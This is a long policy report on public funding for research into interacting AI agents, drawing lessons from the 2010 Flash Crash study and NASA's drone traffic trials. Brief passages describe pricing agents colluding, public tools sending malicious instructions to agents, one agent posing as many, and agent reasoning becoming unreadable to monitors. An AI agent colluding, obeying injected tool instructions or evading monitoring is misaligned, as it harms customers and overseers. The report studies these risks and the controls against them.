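The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. This protects public money, but a small non-profit may struggle to pay salaries before the grant arrives. In exceptional cases, AISI will consider one advance payment.

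DSIT promised a second round for summer 2026, but it seems not to have opened. By August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

DSIT's announcement doesn't divide the £27 million by topic, so it doesn't show how much pays for research on interacting agents. The share may be small. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Both goals concern misaligned systems, so neither applies very well to a case where a thousand purchasing agents, each working as intended, empty a warehouse because they all reorder at once.

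The closest research area is economics and game theory. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the area's aim as finding incentives that lead strategic agents to "desirable equilibria". In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Two patient sellers who both keep prices high are in equilibrium, but not a desirable one for their customers, so research in this area could help to prevent collusion. However, AISI mainly wants the research to make alignment methods more robust, so some projects may study only one AI system and the people who oversee it.

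### The October 2026 package

In October 2026, the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI. It had allocated £240 million to the institute in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The new funding is half that amount, though the two sums may cover different periods.

The new money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury's description doesn't mention interacting agents or set aside a share for them. About 6% of the £120 million would match the entire $10 million joint call, at the exchange rate that the news service CNA gave in October.

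Two other parts of the package deal with agents more directly. The government will spend £40 million on one of them, a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will mostly act after something has gone wrong, but its records could be very useful to researchers, who have few detailed accounts of real incidents.

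The government will also put £60 million into a National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents for defence. If attackers use agents too, the two sides will form a multi-agent system in which each side tries to deceive the other. A fault that spread among the defending agents could leave many organisations exposed at once. The Treasury plans to explore a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of such agents in important services and industry. AISI could use that trial to test the defending agents as a group.

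### Australia's study of agents that cross organisational boundaries

Governments can also commission experts to bring together what is already known. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study agents that interact with other organisations' agents. The resulting report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts these systems by how much governance the agents share.

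In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as the terms of an online marketplace. In the third, open environments, agents interact without a common authority. The tier depends on where an organisation deploys its agents, not on how capable they are.

One of the study's worked cases is an unauthorised purchase. A company that needs servers lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent on a marketplace for several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, and it agrees to pay more than $10,000.

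If both agents belonged to the same company, the company could cancel the order. On the marketplace, the buyer has to use the dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the servers. In an open environment, there might be no dispute process, and the buyer might not know who owns the other agent.

Reid and colleagues trace how a risk factor leads to a failure and then to harm. Here, one risk factor is that the company can't reverse a deal alone once another organisation acts on it. The failure is the unauthorised deal, and the harm is the overspending. They sort the possible controls into four types:

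- Prevention: the agent asks for confirmation before it commits to the deal.
- Recovery: the marketplace gives both sides a cooling-off period before the deal becomes final.
- Assurance: the company regularly changes a limit in a test and checks that the agent obeys the new one.
- Foundational controls: reliable identities and records show which agent agreed to what, and when.

The company can make its own agent ask for confirmation, but only the marketplace can impose a cooling-off period on both sides. That period burdens honest sellers, who must hold stock for orders that may be cancelled. A buyer's agent might order from ten suppliers and then cancel nine of the orders. Researchers could test how long the period should be to prevent more losses than it causes.

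The study pairs many other failures with controls, and the people who can apply the controls change from one tier to the next:

| Tier | Failure | Some of the controls | Who can apply them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | An error passes from agent to agent | Standard forms for handing over work; a check of the result against the original task | The organisation |
| Singular | Several agents agree on the same wrong answer | Different models; answers given before the agents see one another's | The organisation |
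| Federated | Sellers' agents keep prices high | Review of the agents' reasoning; monitoring of prices across the market | Sellers and the marketplace |
| Federated | Agents use up a shared resource | Quotas, charges and automatic limits | Whoever runs the shared system |
| Open | One agent poses as many | Identities tied to verified people | Providers of public infrastructure, which is still immature |
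| Open | A public tool sends agents malicious instructions | Signatures on tools; agents that treat a tool's output as untrusted | Tool publishers, registries and each organisation |

The pairing is particularly useful against collusion. A seller could monitor its own pricing agent, but it profits if the agent colludes. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the shared rules must make this monitoring compulsory.

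They don't test the controls, rank them or recommend policies. The evidence behind the table is uneven, but it is fairly good for agents that agree on a wrong answer. One cited study of more than 350 language models found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using different models therefore helps less than one might hope.

The evidence is much thinner for open environments. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents taking over their shared infrastructure at scale, but there are early signs of some of the conditions for it. They cite AISI research on public servers that supply tools to agents, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. That is nearly 90 agents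 per person, so a reputation system that counted each agent's vote would be easy to cheat.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and, encouragingly, had yet to see any company deliberately connect agents across different parts of its business. Most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow jobs and strict limits. But a company may already have a multi-agent system without realising it, because the "customer" using its service agent may be another agent.

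### What the study leaves open

Reid and colleagues list problems that no single organisation can solve, several of which would suit a public institute.

Technical standards exist for credentials that identify AI agents, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which helped make secure websites nearly universal by issuing free, automatic certificates. An issuer for agents would also need a way to cancel credentials. Current decentralised systems mostly rely on credentials that expire quickly, which suits an agent that works for an hour better than one that works for a year. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise this, but write that none has taken it on.

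Incident data are also scarce. Public databases record failures that have already become news, while companies do not disclose the subtler ones they find internally. An institute could collect confidential reports and publish the patterns without naming the companies. The British government is considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services and not to AI companies. An institute would then receive reports from the operators affected by incidents but lack the AI companies' own records.

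It is also unclear how long people will be able to read agents' reasoning, as METR did after the July 2026 incident. Reid and colleagues point out that the reasoning is readable partly by luck, and that training agents to be more efficient could gradually make it unreadable. Each developer has an incentive to accept a small loss of readability in return for better performance. An institute that tests every major model could measure readability from one release to the next and tell ministers if it was declining.

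Nobody knows how an organisation should approve a general-purpose agent. Conventional risk assessment starts with a full list of what a system will do, and no such list exists for an agent that can take on almost any office task. Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could approve each of the agent's plans, or treat the agent like an apprentice who earns more freedom over time. The second approach suits agents less well than people, because the threat of losing the job helps deter an apprentice from causing harm but has little effect on an agent.

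### Standards and a funding proposal in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on some of these problems. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST has also sought comments on how existing ways of identifying users and granting permissions could work for agents.

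This is an important start, since rival companies' agents can't check each other's credentials without common formats. But a standard only describes a good credential, and somebody still has to issue it, cancel it and persuade others to trust it. In August, six months after the launch, Reid and colleagues still found no such issuer. NIST's standards are also usually voluntary, so they are likely to work best where companies gain by adopting them, as with payments, and to do less about collusion, because companies profit from it.

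The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published a broader proposal by one of its policy fellows. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) lists preparing for a world with many AI agents as one of three research priorities. Kraprayoon argues that companies may neglect multi-agent failures because it is unclear who would be liable for them. This is another reason to fund research on attribution, since a company has less incentive to prevent an accident if nobody can show that it was responsible.

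Kraprayoon proposes a consortium of government, companies and universities, led jointly by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds basic research. The NSF would also make small, fast grants for early ideas. Speed matters because the models may be out of date before an ordinary grant round finishes. Under a fellowship programme, some early-career researchers would manage these grants for fixed terms, while others would receive support for their own work. Kraprayoon estimates that the programme, including the grants, would cost about $40 million a year, or $5–10 million for a pilot.

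Agencies could begin without new laws by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. This resembles a set-aside, but agencies could reverse it as easily as they made it. The memo covers AI hardware security and model testing as well as agents, so only part of the money would go to multi-agent research.

### Developers that fund their own examiners

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its £27 million in funding. Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS also support it. Critics can reasonably object that these companies are helping to pay for research meant to reveal problems with their own products.

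A company could influence research without suppressing results. A scientist who hopes for another grant, or for early access to the next model, may choose a question that won't embarrass the funder. For example, pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues suggest that markets may be safer when sellers use a variety of AI systems. A developer that wants every seller to use its model has little reason to encourage more research on this.

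The government has mixed motives too. DSIT wants safe AI, but it also wants more people to use AI, and it presents alignment research as a way to build their trust. The technology trade body techUK had lobbied for more money for AISI and counted the £120 million as a win in its *Budget Bytes* (2026). This might mean that companies value good testing, or that they don't expect the institute to cause them much trouble.

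Supporters of the arrangement can reply that the companies supply money, models and computing power that researchers need. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in DSIT's announcement that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. It also seems fair for companies to help pay for research into the risks they create.

This reply is much stronger for access to models than for funding. Only OpenAI can give researchers access to its unreleased models, but a government can replace £5.6 million in cash. Computing power is in between, because a government can buy it but may not want to pay the price. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million the government is spending on it. A programme that relies this heavily on credits would find it hard to offend the companies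 that provide them.

Good rules could settle much of the dispute over company funding. Companies should pay into a common pool before anyone chooses the projects, so that no company can pick the research its money supports. Their employees could advise on whether an experiment is feasible, but shouldn't score or veto applications. The institute should also publish the reviewers' names and interests, and how much it spends on each topic.

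The expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction are mostly academics, but they include a research scientist at Google DeepMind. DSIT didn't explain in its announcement who chose the 60 projects or whether the companies had a vote.

Researchers also need the right to publish without a company's approval. A company could have, for example, 30 days to point out trade secrets or security flaws in a draft, and the institute would decide what to remove. If researchers registered their questions publicly at the start, outsiders would notice when a study went unpublished. The Australian study is a partial model because the Gradient Institute kept the copyright and its researchers took full responsibility for the conclusions. Kraprayoon's memo covers who may use the consortium's inventions but has no rules on publication or project selection.

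Companies should also agree in advance to keep a model available to researchers for a fixed period, whatever the results show. Otherwise, a company could end awkward research by withdrawing the model. A company might refuse to contribute on these terms. If OpenAI withdrew its cash, AISI could replace it with less than 5% of the extra £120 million, but the government would have to negotiate for access to OpenAI's models or require it by law.

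## The UK study of computer trading in financial markets, 2010–2012

Britain paid for research on large numbers of interacting automated agents more than a decade before Scaling Trust. The agents were trading programs, which bought and sold investments with little or no human involvement. They were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they belonged to rival firms and reacted to one another within fractions of a second. The most famous accident involving them was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

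### How the Flash Crash happened

The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated jointly with the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They published preliminary findings after 12 days and a full account on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analysed four days of E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts.

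Share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

This rule could create a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next. If 40,000 traded, it would try to sell 3,600, even if most of the extra trades came from a few firms passing the same contracts back and forth.

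Something like this happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold very little at any time, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The traders soon had to sell what they had bought, often to each other. According to the regulators, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

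Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. In 13 minutes the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. One sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, the exchange stops all trades but still lets traders place, change and cancel orders, then reopens with an auction. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover. Five seconds is too short for most people to react, so the pause probably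 helped by giving other programs time to offer to buy.

The pause didn't cover shares, and many of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary savers' stop orders. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price didn't meet the 60% threshold and had to accept the loss. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

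### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed, the fund company that made the sale, denied that its trades were disruptive. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported the company's argument that its 75,000 E-mini contracts were only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. But most of the other trading was back-and-forth buying and selling, while the fund only sold. Its sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position that year, and was nearly 19 times the largest position the high-frequency traders ever held.

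Researchers also disagree about how the fund's program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were of that kind.

The role of high-frequency traders is harder to settle. An early draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The version published in 2017 emphasised that the traders' behaviour did not change when prices fell. Both can be true, because a program that sells whenever it holds too much is harmless when there are plenty of buyers but pushes prices down when buyers are scarce. A regulator who tested one of these programs on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

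In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. These orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists still dispute how much he contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they couldn't have seen his cancelled orders. A record of AI agents' purchases would have the same gap unless it also included the offers they withdrew.

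In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already said that there was "no one culprit" for the crash. He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, scarce buyers, the large sale and the links between markets. That still seems the best summary, but it is awkward for regulators because no single firm could have prevented the crash by fixing its own program.

### The Foresight project

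By 2012, high-frequency trading made up about 30% of share trading in Britain and possibly more than 60% in the United States. The European Union was considering strict new rules, but there was little evidence about what those rules would do. HM Treasury sponsored a study to provide more, according to the UK Government's *Future of computer trading* (2012). The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, ran it through its Foresight programme. The study lasted two years, according to the UK Government's *Foresight report on computer trading shows benefits to financial markets*.

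The Government Office for Science published the results in October 2012 in *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*. More than 150 academics and other experts from over 20 countries took part in the study, and a further 350 people advised on which issues to consider. The executive summary does not include the study's cost.

The study was mainly a commissioned review. Its experts wrote 31 papers on topics such as crashes, feedback between trading strategies, and experimental markets where people trade alongside programs. Another 19 papers assessed the economic effects of possible rules. All 50 went through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. The project also surveyed investors, interviewed traders, held workshops in London, New York and Singapore, and considered how markets might look in 2022.

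Clara Furse, a former chief executive of the London Stock Exchange, chaired the group of seven that oversaw the work. The other members were five academics and the head of a trading technology company. Furse and the company head brought practical knowledge of markets, though critics of fast trading could reasonably have asked for someone from a pension fund too.

The Government Office for Science concluded that computer trading had made markets somewhat better in normal times by making trading cheaper and making it easier to buy or sell without moving the price. The office found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile. But the firms that now provided most of the offers to buy and sell had little capital and no duty to keep trading in a crisis, so those offers could disappear suddenly. The office also warned about "normalisation of deviance", where people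 get used to small crashes until a disastrous one happens.

### Which rules the evidence supported

The project assessed ten possible rules and clearly supported two of them.

The first was circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading when a market is in trouble. Researchers have proposed automatic halts for AI agents based on them. Most circuit breakers react to trades that have already happened at bad prices. The project thought that circuit breakers that react to waiting orders, as the Chicago safeguard did, might be particularly effective. It also said that linked markets need to coordinate their halts in a crisis. On 6 May, for example, shares kept falling after the futures market had paused.

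The second was coordination of tick sizes. A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. If one exchange cuts its tick from 1p to 0.1p, a trader there can outbid others who are offering £10.00 for a share by offering £10.001. Orders then move to that exchange, and its rivals cut their ticks too. Tiny ticks make posting a large offer less attractive because anyone can get ahead of it for almost nothing. The project supported a coordinated minimum tick size for groups of exchanges, but doubted that a uniform policy for all of Europe would be best.

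The study opposed minimum resting times, which would force traders to leave each order open for a set period. Suppose a trader offers to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 and can't cancel for half a second. If bad news then cuts the shares' value to £9.90, a faster trader can still sell her the shares at £10.00, and she loses £100. If this happens to one order in 20, she loses half a penny per share on average, so she has to offer at least half a penny less from the start. Ordinary sellers then get a worse price while some of the fastest traders profit, the opposite of what the rule's supporters wanted.

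The project was also sceptical of limits on the ratio of orders to completed trades, which were meant to stop manipulators who flood the market with orders and then cancel them. A firm that honestly offers the same shares on ten exchanges has to update all ten offers whenever the price changes, so it might send 100 orders for each trade and have the same ratio as a manipulator. The project preferred fees for excessive messages and better detection of manipulation, but admitted that there was too little evidence to be sure.

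Requiring firms to notify regulators of their algorithms would have cost too much and probably wouldn't have prevented many accidents. For example, the rule that the fund's selling program followed on 6 May can be stated in one sentence, and a regulator who had read it might well have approved it.

The project expected problems with requiring market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell, to keep quoting prices. Modern market makers often buy on one exchange and sell on another, so requiring them to do both on each exchange might drive some away. The project called a ban on everything except call auctions, which execute orders together at set times, "unrealistic and draconian". Such a ban would have removed most of the advantage of speed but made it hard for traders to offset a risk in one market with a trade in another. The project thought exchanges should mostly decide for themselves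 whether to reward traders who post offers and charge those who accept them. European evidence was too limited to determine where to cap private "dark" trading. The tenth proposal concerned competing exchanges that together act like one market, and the project described the problems without recommending a clear solution.

The Government Office for Science also warned against choosing the rules one at a time, because they affect each other. A market with good circuit breakers may need fewer other protections.

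### What the European Union adopted

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, passed in 2014 and applied from January 2018. The comparison below includes its companion regulation.

| Proposed rule | Foresight project | MiFID II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | Supported | Required, but each exchange sets its own triggers |
| Coordinated tick sizes | Supported for groups of exchanges | Required across the EU, with ticks that depend on a share's price and how often it trades |
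| Minimum resting times | Opposed | Left out |
| Limits on order-to-trade ratios | Sceptical, with too little evidence | Required |
| Notification of algorithms | Opposed | Required in a limited form |
| Duties on market makers | Opposed | Required for some firms |
| Caps on dark trading | Too little evidence | Required |
| Call auctions only | Opposed | Left out |
| Rules on payments for posting offers | Advised regulators to focus elsewhere | Payments allowed, with some limits |

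Legislators adopted both measures that the project supported. However, the European Commission had already proposed circuit breakers, tick sizes and order-to-trade limits in October 2011, a year before the project finished. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence that the research influenced the law.

The study is more likely to have influenced policy on minimum resting times. In October 2012, the month the report came out, the European Parliament voted to require orders to stay open for at least half a second. The final law had no such rule. The research may have helped the rule's opponents, but trading firms were also lobbying against it.

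In three other cases, legislators adopted something close to what the project had advised against or doubted, partly for political reasons. Many voters and pension funds saw high-frequency trading as unfair, and in 2013 Germany had passed its own law limiting orders. But the project had found only that the evidence on order-to-trade limits was insufficient, and legislators have to decide such questions even when the evidence is weak. The notification rule was also milder than some earlier proposals. A firm has to tell its regulator that it uses algorithms, and the regulator can then ask how they work. This is much cheaper than examining every program in advance, and it could be useful after an accident.

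### Whether the rules worked

Later experience with circuit breakers has been mixed. In March 2020, US stock markets paused for 15 minutes on four days as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed without a repeat of the Flash Crash. But on 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and their value was hard to judge when some of those shares weren't trading. The halts were designed for individual securities and worked badly when hundreds happened together.

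China's circuit breaker did worse. In January 2016, it closed the stock market for the day twice in its first four days of use, and regulators abandoned it. Traders may have rushed to sell before the breaker halted trading, so it might have caused some of the falls that triggered it.

Evidence on tick sizes is better because the SEC arranged an experiment. From 2016 to 2018, US exchanges raised the tick size from one cent to five for about 1,200 smaller companies and left it unchanged for a comparison group. Traders posted larger offers, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened and small trades became more expensive. This fits the project's view that tick sizes matter a lot and that one size is unlikely to suit every share.

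The effects of order-to-trade limits seem to depend on how the limits are designed. In 2012, Milan's stock exchange began to charge traders who sent too many orders relative to their trades. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne, two economists who had helped to draft the Foresight report, found that after the charge began, it became harder to trade large amounts without moving the price. Oslo's exchange introduced a charge in the same year, and another team of economists found no such effect there. Oslo had exempted many orders that were useful to other traders, such as those that stayed open for at least a second.

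These rules did not end flash crashes. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created orders for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of this, and its program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Share prices briefly plunged in several European countries. No one can know how much worse this would have been before MiFID II.

### Why researchers could study it

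Every E-mini trade took place on one electronic exchange, which recorded the price, quantity, buyer's account, seller's account and time to the nearest second. The exchange gave these records to the CFTC. Kirilenko and colleagues could use the records because several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC. They had to combine accounts into groups before publishing so that nobody could identify a particular firm's strategy.

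Regulators could also demand data on shares. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that two weeks after the crash, the SEC had analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, along with the best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. Academics outside the regulators had much less data. Many studies of high-frequency trading used data from NASDAQ's exchanges alone, which handled only about a third of trading in NASDAQ's own stocks. The Foresight researchers found no direct evidence that fast trading had increased market manipulation, but they lacked data detailed enough to identify it.

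For this reason, the Government Office for Science recommended accurate, synchronised timestamps and suggested a European centre to collect and standardise trading data. MiFID II adopted the timestamp recommendation and required the fastest firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time.

Most of these conditions don't hold for AI agents on the open internet. Several companies may each hold part of the record of one purchase, as with the school's laptop chargers. If their clocks differ by two seconds, an investigator may not be able to tell which of two agents raised its price first. An exchange has identified the firm behind each trading account, but an agent may have no verified owner. Agents also negotiate in ordinary language, which is much harder to compare than prices and quantities. No single regulator can demand records from everyone involved.

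Researchers studying AI agents can sometimes read the agents' reasoning, as METR did after the July 2026 incident, whereas the investigators of 2010 had to infer motives from trades. But all the agents in the July incident belonged to one company. To study agents with different owners, a funder could start with online marketplaces, whose operators are in a similar position to an exchange. An operator could admit only agents with verified owners and synchronised clocks, and keep records of withdrawn offers as well as sales. A public agency could then give approved researchers access to these records, under rules that, like the CFTC's, protect each company's strategy.

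### What it cost to start late

The study began after fast trading had already transformed the markets, which made it hard to tell what fast trading had caused. For example, pension funds complained that manipulation had increased, and the researchers identified three possible explanations. Fast traders might be exploiting slower ones, fast trading might have made manipulation easier for everybody, or the cause might be another change, such as the spread of trading across many exchanges. Each explanation called for a different response. Exchanges could have made it easier to tell which was right by introducing high-speed access in some shares before others, as the SEC later did with tick sizes.

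Because the research came late, it also had to deal with an industry that already depended on fast trading. The Government Office for Science cautioned regulators against undoing the benefits that fast trading had brought. That advice was sensible in 2012, but it made proposals such as regular call auctions much harder to adopt than they would have been before firms had spent heavily on speed.

The report came out almost two and a half years after the Flash Crash, and MiFID II began to apply more than five years later. Some protection came sooner. Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares, while its staff were still investigating the cause. Regulators could act this quickly because a pause is easy to adjust or remove and they already had authority over every exchange that would have to use it.

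## NASA's research on air traffic management for drones

NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, started its drone research early, unlike the Foresight project. It began testing a traffic system for drones in August 2015, when companies still needed a special exemption to fly them commercially in the United States, and finished its flight tests in 2019. The main US rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight was still unfinished seven years later.

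### Why drones needed their own system

Air traffic controllers ordinarily track aircraft by radar and tell pilots where to go. Most small drones fly below 400 feet, where controllers often have neither radar coverage nor radio contact. A delivery company doesn't know when a surveyor plans to photograph a roof along one of its routes. A pilot who can see her drone can also look out for others. Once the drone is out of sight, she needs another way to know what is nearby, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, found that many operators couldn't afford to build such a system on their own.

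Demand was growing quickly. The FAA had issued fewer than ten commercial exemptions by January 2015 and more than 300 by December. In slides on the project, Parimal Kopardekar, the NASA engineer who proposed the traffic system, cited a forecast of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2020. Americans had registered only about 900,000 drones of all kinds by August 2022, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Implementation Plan* (2023). The two figures aren't directly comparable, but growth seems to have been slower than expected, which gave researchers more time.

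### How two operators share the same airspace

NASA called its design Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management, or UTM. Each operator sends its flight plans to a service supplier, usually a private company, and the suppliers exchange plans with one another. The FAA sets the rules and can close airspace at any time, but it doesn't clear each flight.

Suppose a company wants to inspect a phone mast. It reserves the air around the mast from the ground to 250 feet, between 9:45 and 10:15. A pharmacy then plans a delivery that passes the mast at 200 to 300 feet, between 10:00 and 10:12. Two plans conflict only if they overlap in area, height and time, and these overlap in all three.

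The pharmacy's supplier finds the conflict before take-off. It can send the drone around the mast, raise its route to between 300 and 400 feet, or delay the flight until 10:15. It can also ask the other supplier whether the inspection could stay below 200 feet. If the inspection company agrees, both drones can fly at the same time.

During the flights, each drone reports its position (once a second in NASA's tests). If wind pushes the inspection drone out of its reserved space, its supplier warns the others. If a fire breaks out nearby, the authorities can reserve the area for emergency drones, and both suppliers have to change their plans. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes how NASA tested such priority flights. The operators are responsible for avoiding collisions throughout.

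The method depends on all operators measuring altitude the same way. In later FAA trials, some operators measured it by air pressure and others by height above a model of sea level. If two operators use different references, plans that appear to be 50 feet apart vertically might not be.

### Four levels of difficulty

NASA divided the research into four Technical Capability Levels. It ranked them by risk, based on how many people and how much property were on the ground, how many crewed aircraft were nearby, and how close together the drones flew. NASA planned to test a new level every 12 to 18 months.

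| Level | Setting | Main flight tests | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Remote areas, with drones in sight | Crows Landing, California, August 2015 | 108 flights, 10 aircraft, 11 partners |
| 1 | The same | Six FAA test sites, 19 April 2016 | 102 real operations and 67 simulated ones |
| 2 | Sparsely populated areas, with drones out of the pilot's sight | Reno-Stead Airport, Nevada, October 2016 | 74 flights, 11 aircraft, two NASA crews and nine from industry |
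| 2 | The same | Six FAA test sites, 2017 | Three weeks of flights |
| 3 | Moderately populated areas | Test sites in six states, March to May 2018 | 30 partners, 11 uses |
| 4 | Cities | Nevada and Texas, June to August 2019 | Seven service suppliers, and more than 300 data-collection flights in Nevada |

At Crows Landing, a closed airfield, pilots submitted flight plans and NASA's system approved or rejected them. NASA's *First Steps Toward Drone Traffic Management* lists Verizon and several drone companies among the partners. The tests worked well enough for NASA to connect all six FAA test sites, from Alaska to Virginia, to one control centre the following spring.

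*NASA UAS Traffic Management National Campaign Operations across Six UAS Test Sites*, by Rios, Mulfinger and colleagues, reports that 55 of the 169 operations (32.5%) in the 2016 test left their reserved space at least once. After the test, Kopardekar said, "We didn't have any testing problems today," according to SpaceNews. The two accounts can both be true, because NASA's software handled the traffic and took about 20 milliseconds on average to generate a warning, but some operators had reserved too little room for their drones to manoeuvre. The NASA team responded by planning better training for flight crews. In 31 operations, clocks ran ahead of NASA's, the kind of fault that would make an accident hard to reconstruct.

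At Reno, up to five drones flew at once, as far as 1.5 miles from their pilots. *Flight Test Evaluation of an Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) Concept* (Johnson, Jung and colleagues, 2017) describes a scenario in which one drone found a lost hiker and another, on a traffic-monitoring mission, changed course to deliver medical supplies. The system cleared other drones out of the delivery drone's way. However, people on the ground watched the drones when the pilots couldn't, so the test was safer than a real flight beyond the pilot's sight. NASA repeated tests at this level at all six test sites in 2017.

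The third level added moderately populated areas and tested navigation, collision avoidance and exchanges between suppliers. Aweiss, Homola and colleagues (2019), in *Flight Demonstration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)*, concluded that the flights demonstrated "basic feasibility". This modest claim is fair, since the demonstration was not designed to measure how often accidents would happen.

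The city tests produced the most useful numbers. *UAS Service Supplier Network Performance* (Rios, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on the suppliers during the flights. For example, NASA's own test supplier would send a false position for a drone that another supplier managed, and the receiving supplier was supposed to reject it. NASA wanted suppliers to block at least 90% of these attempts. Five of the seven did, but the group as a whole blocked 89.7%, just below the target.

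Suppliers usually passed or failed all six attack tests on a given day. One supplier passed every test in Nevada but failed repeatedly in Texas, so a certificate from Nevada would have been unreliable a few weeks later. Rios and colleagues suspected that many of the failures came from faults in the suppliers' network settings, which change often. They also warned that one or two insecure suppliers weaken trust in the whole system, because the others rely on their data.

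Speed was less important. Messages between suppliers took 189 milliseconds on average. Negotiations missed NASA's one-second limit, and the slowest 5% took more than 3.9 seconds, but the researchers saw little effect on flights. Most negotiation can happen before take-off.

The evidence on crowded airspace is weaker. NASA wanted more than ten aircraft, at least three of them real, within a circle about 400 metres in radius. Most of the successful runs reached the required number, but in some, much of the traffic was simulated. In one run over central Reno, 14 of the 16 drones were simulated. Simulated drones test the suppliers' software well, but they poorly represent how wind and tall buildings affect real drones.

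A later NASA report on the city tests found that the system could resolve any conflicts with other plans before flight for 95% of operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NASA publishes research findings of high-density, urban UTM trials*. Unmanned Airspace also reported that NASA's researchers expected reaching much higher traffic densities to take "some time" but saw no major obstacle in the design.

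### What the regulator would receive, and when

Even if NASA showed that a design worked, only the FAA could allow the flights. In 2015, the two agencies formed a research transition team, a type of joint group they had used for other aviation research since 2007. The team had one leader from each agency, and staff from both served in its four working groups, which covered concepts, data exchange, collision avoidance, and communications and navigation.

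Congress required a research plan in 2016. In the FAA's *2016 UTM RTT Plan* (2016), the team listed what it would deliver and when:

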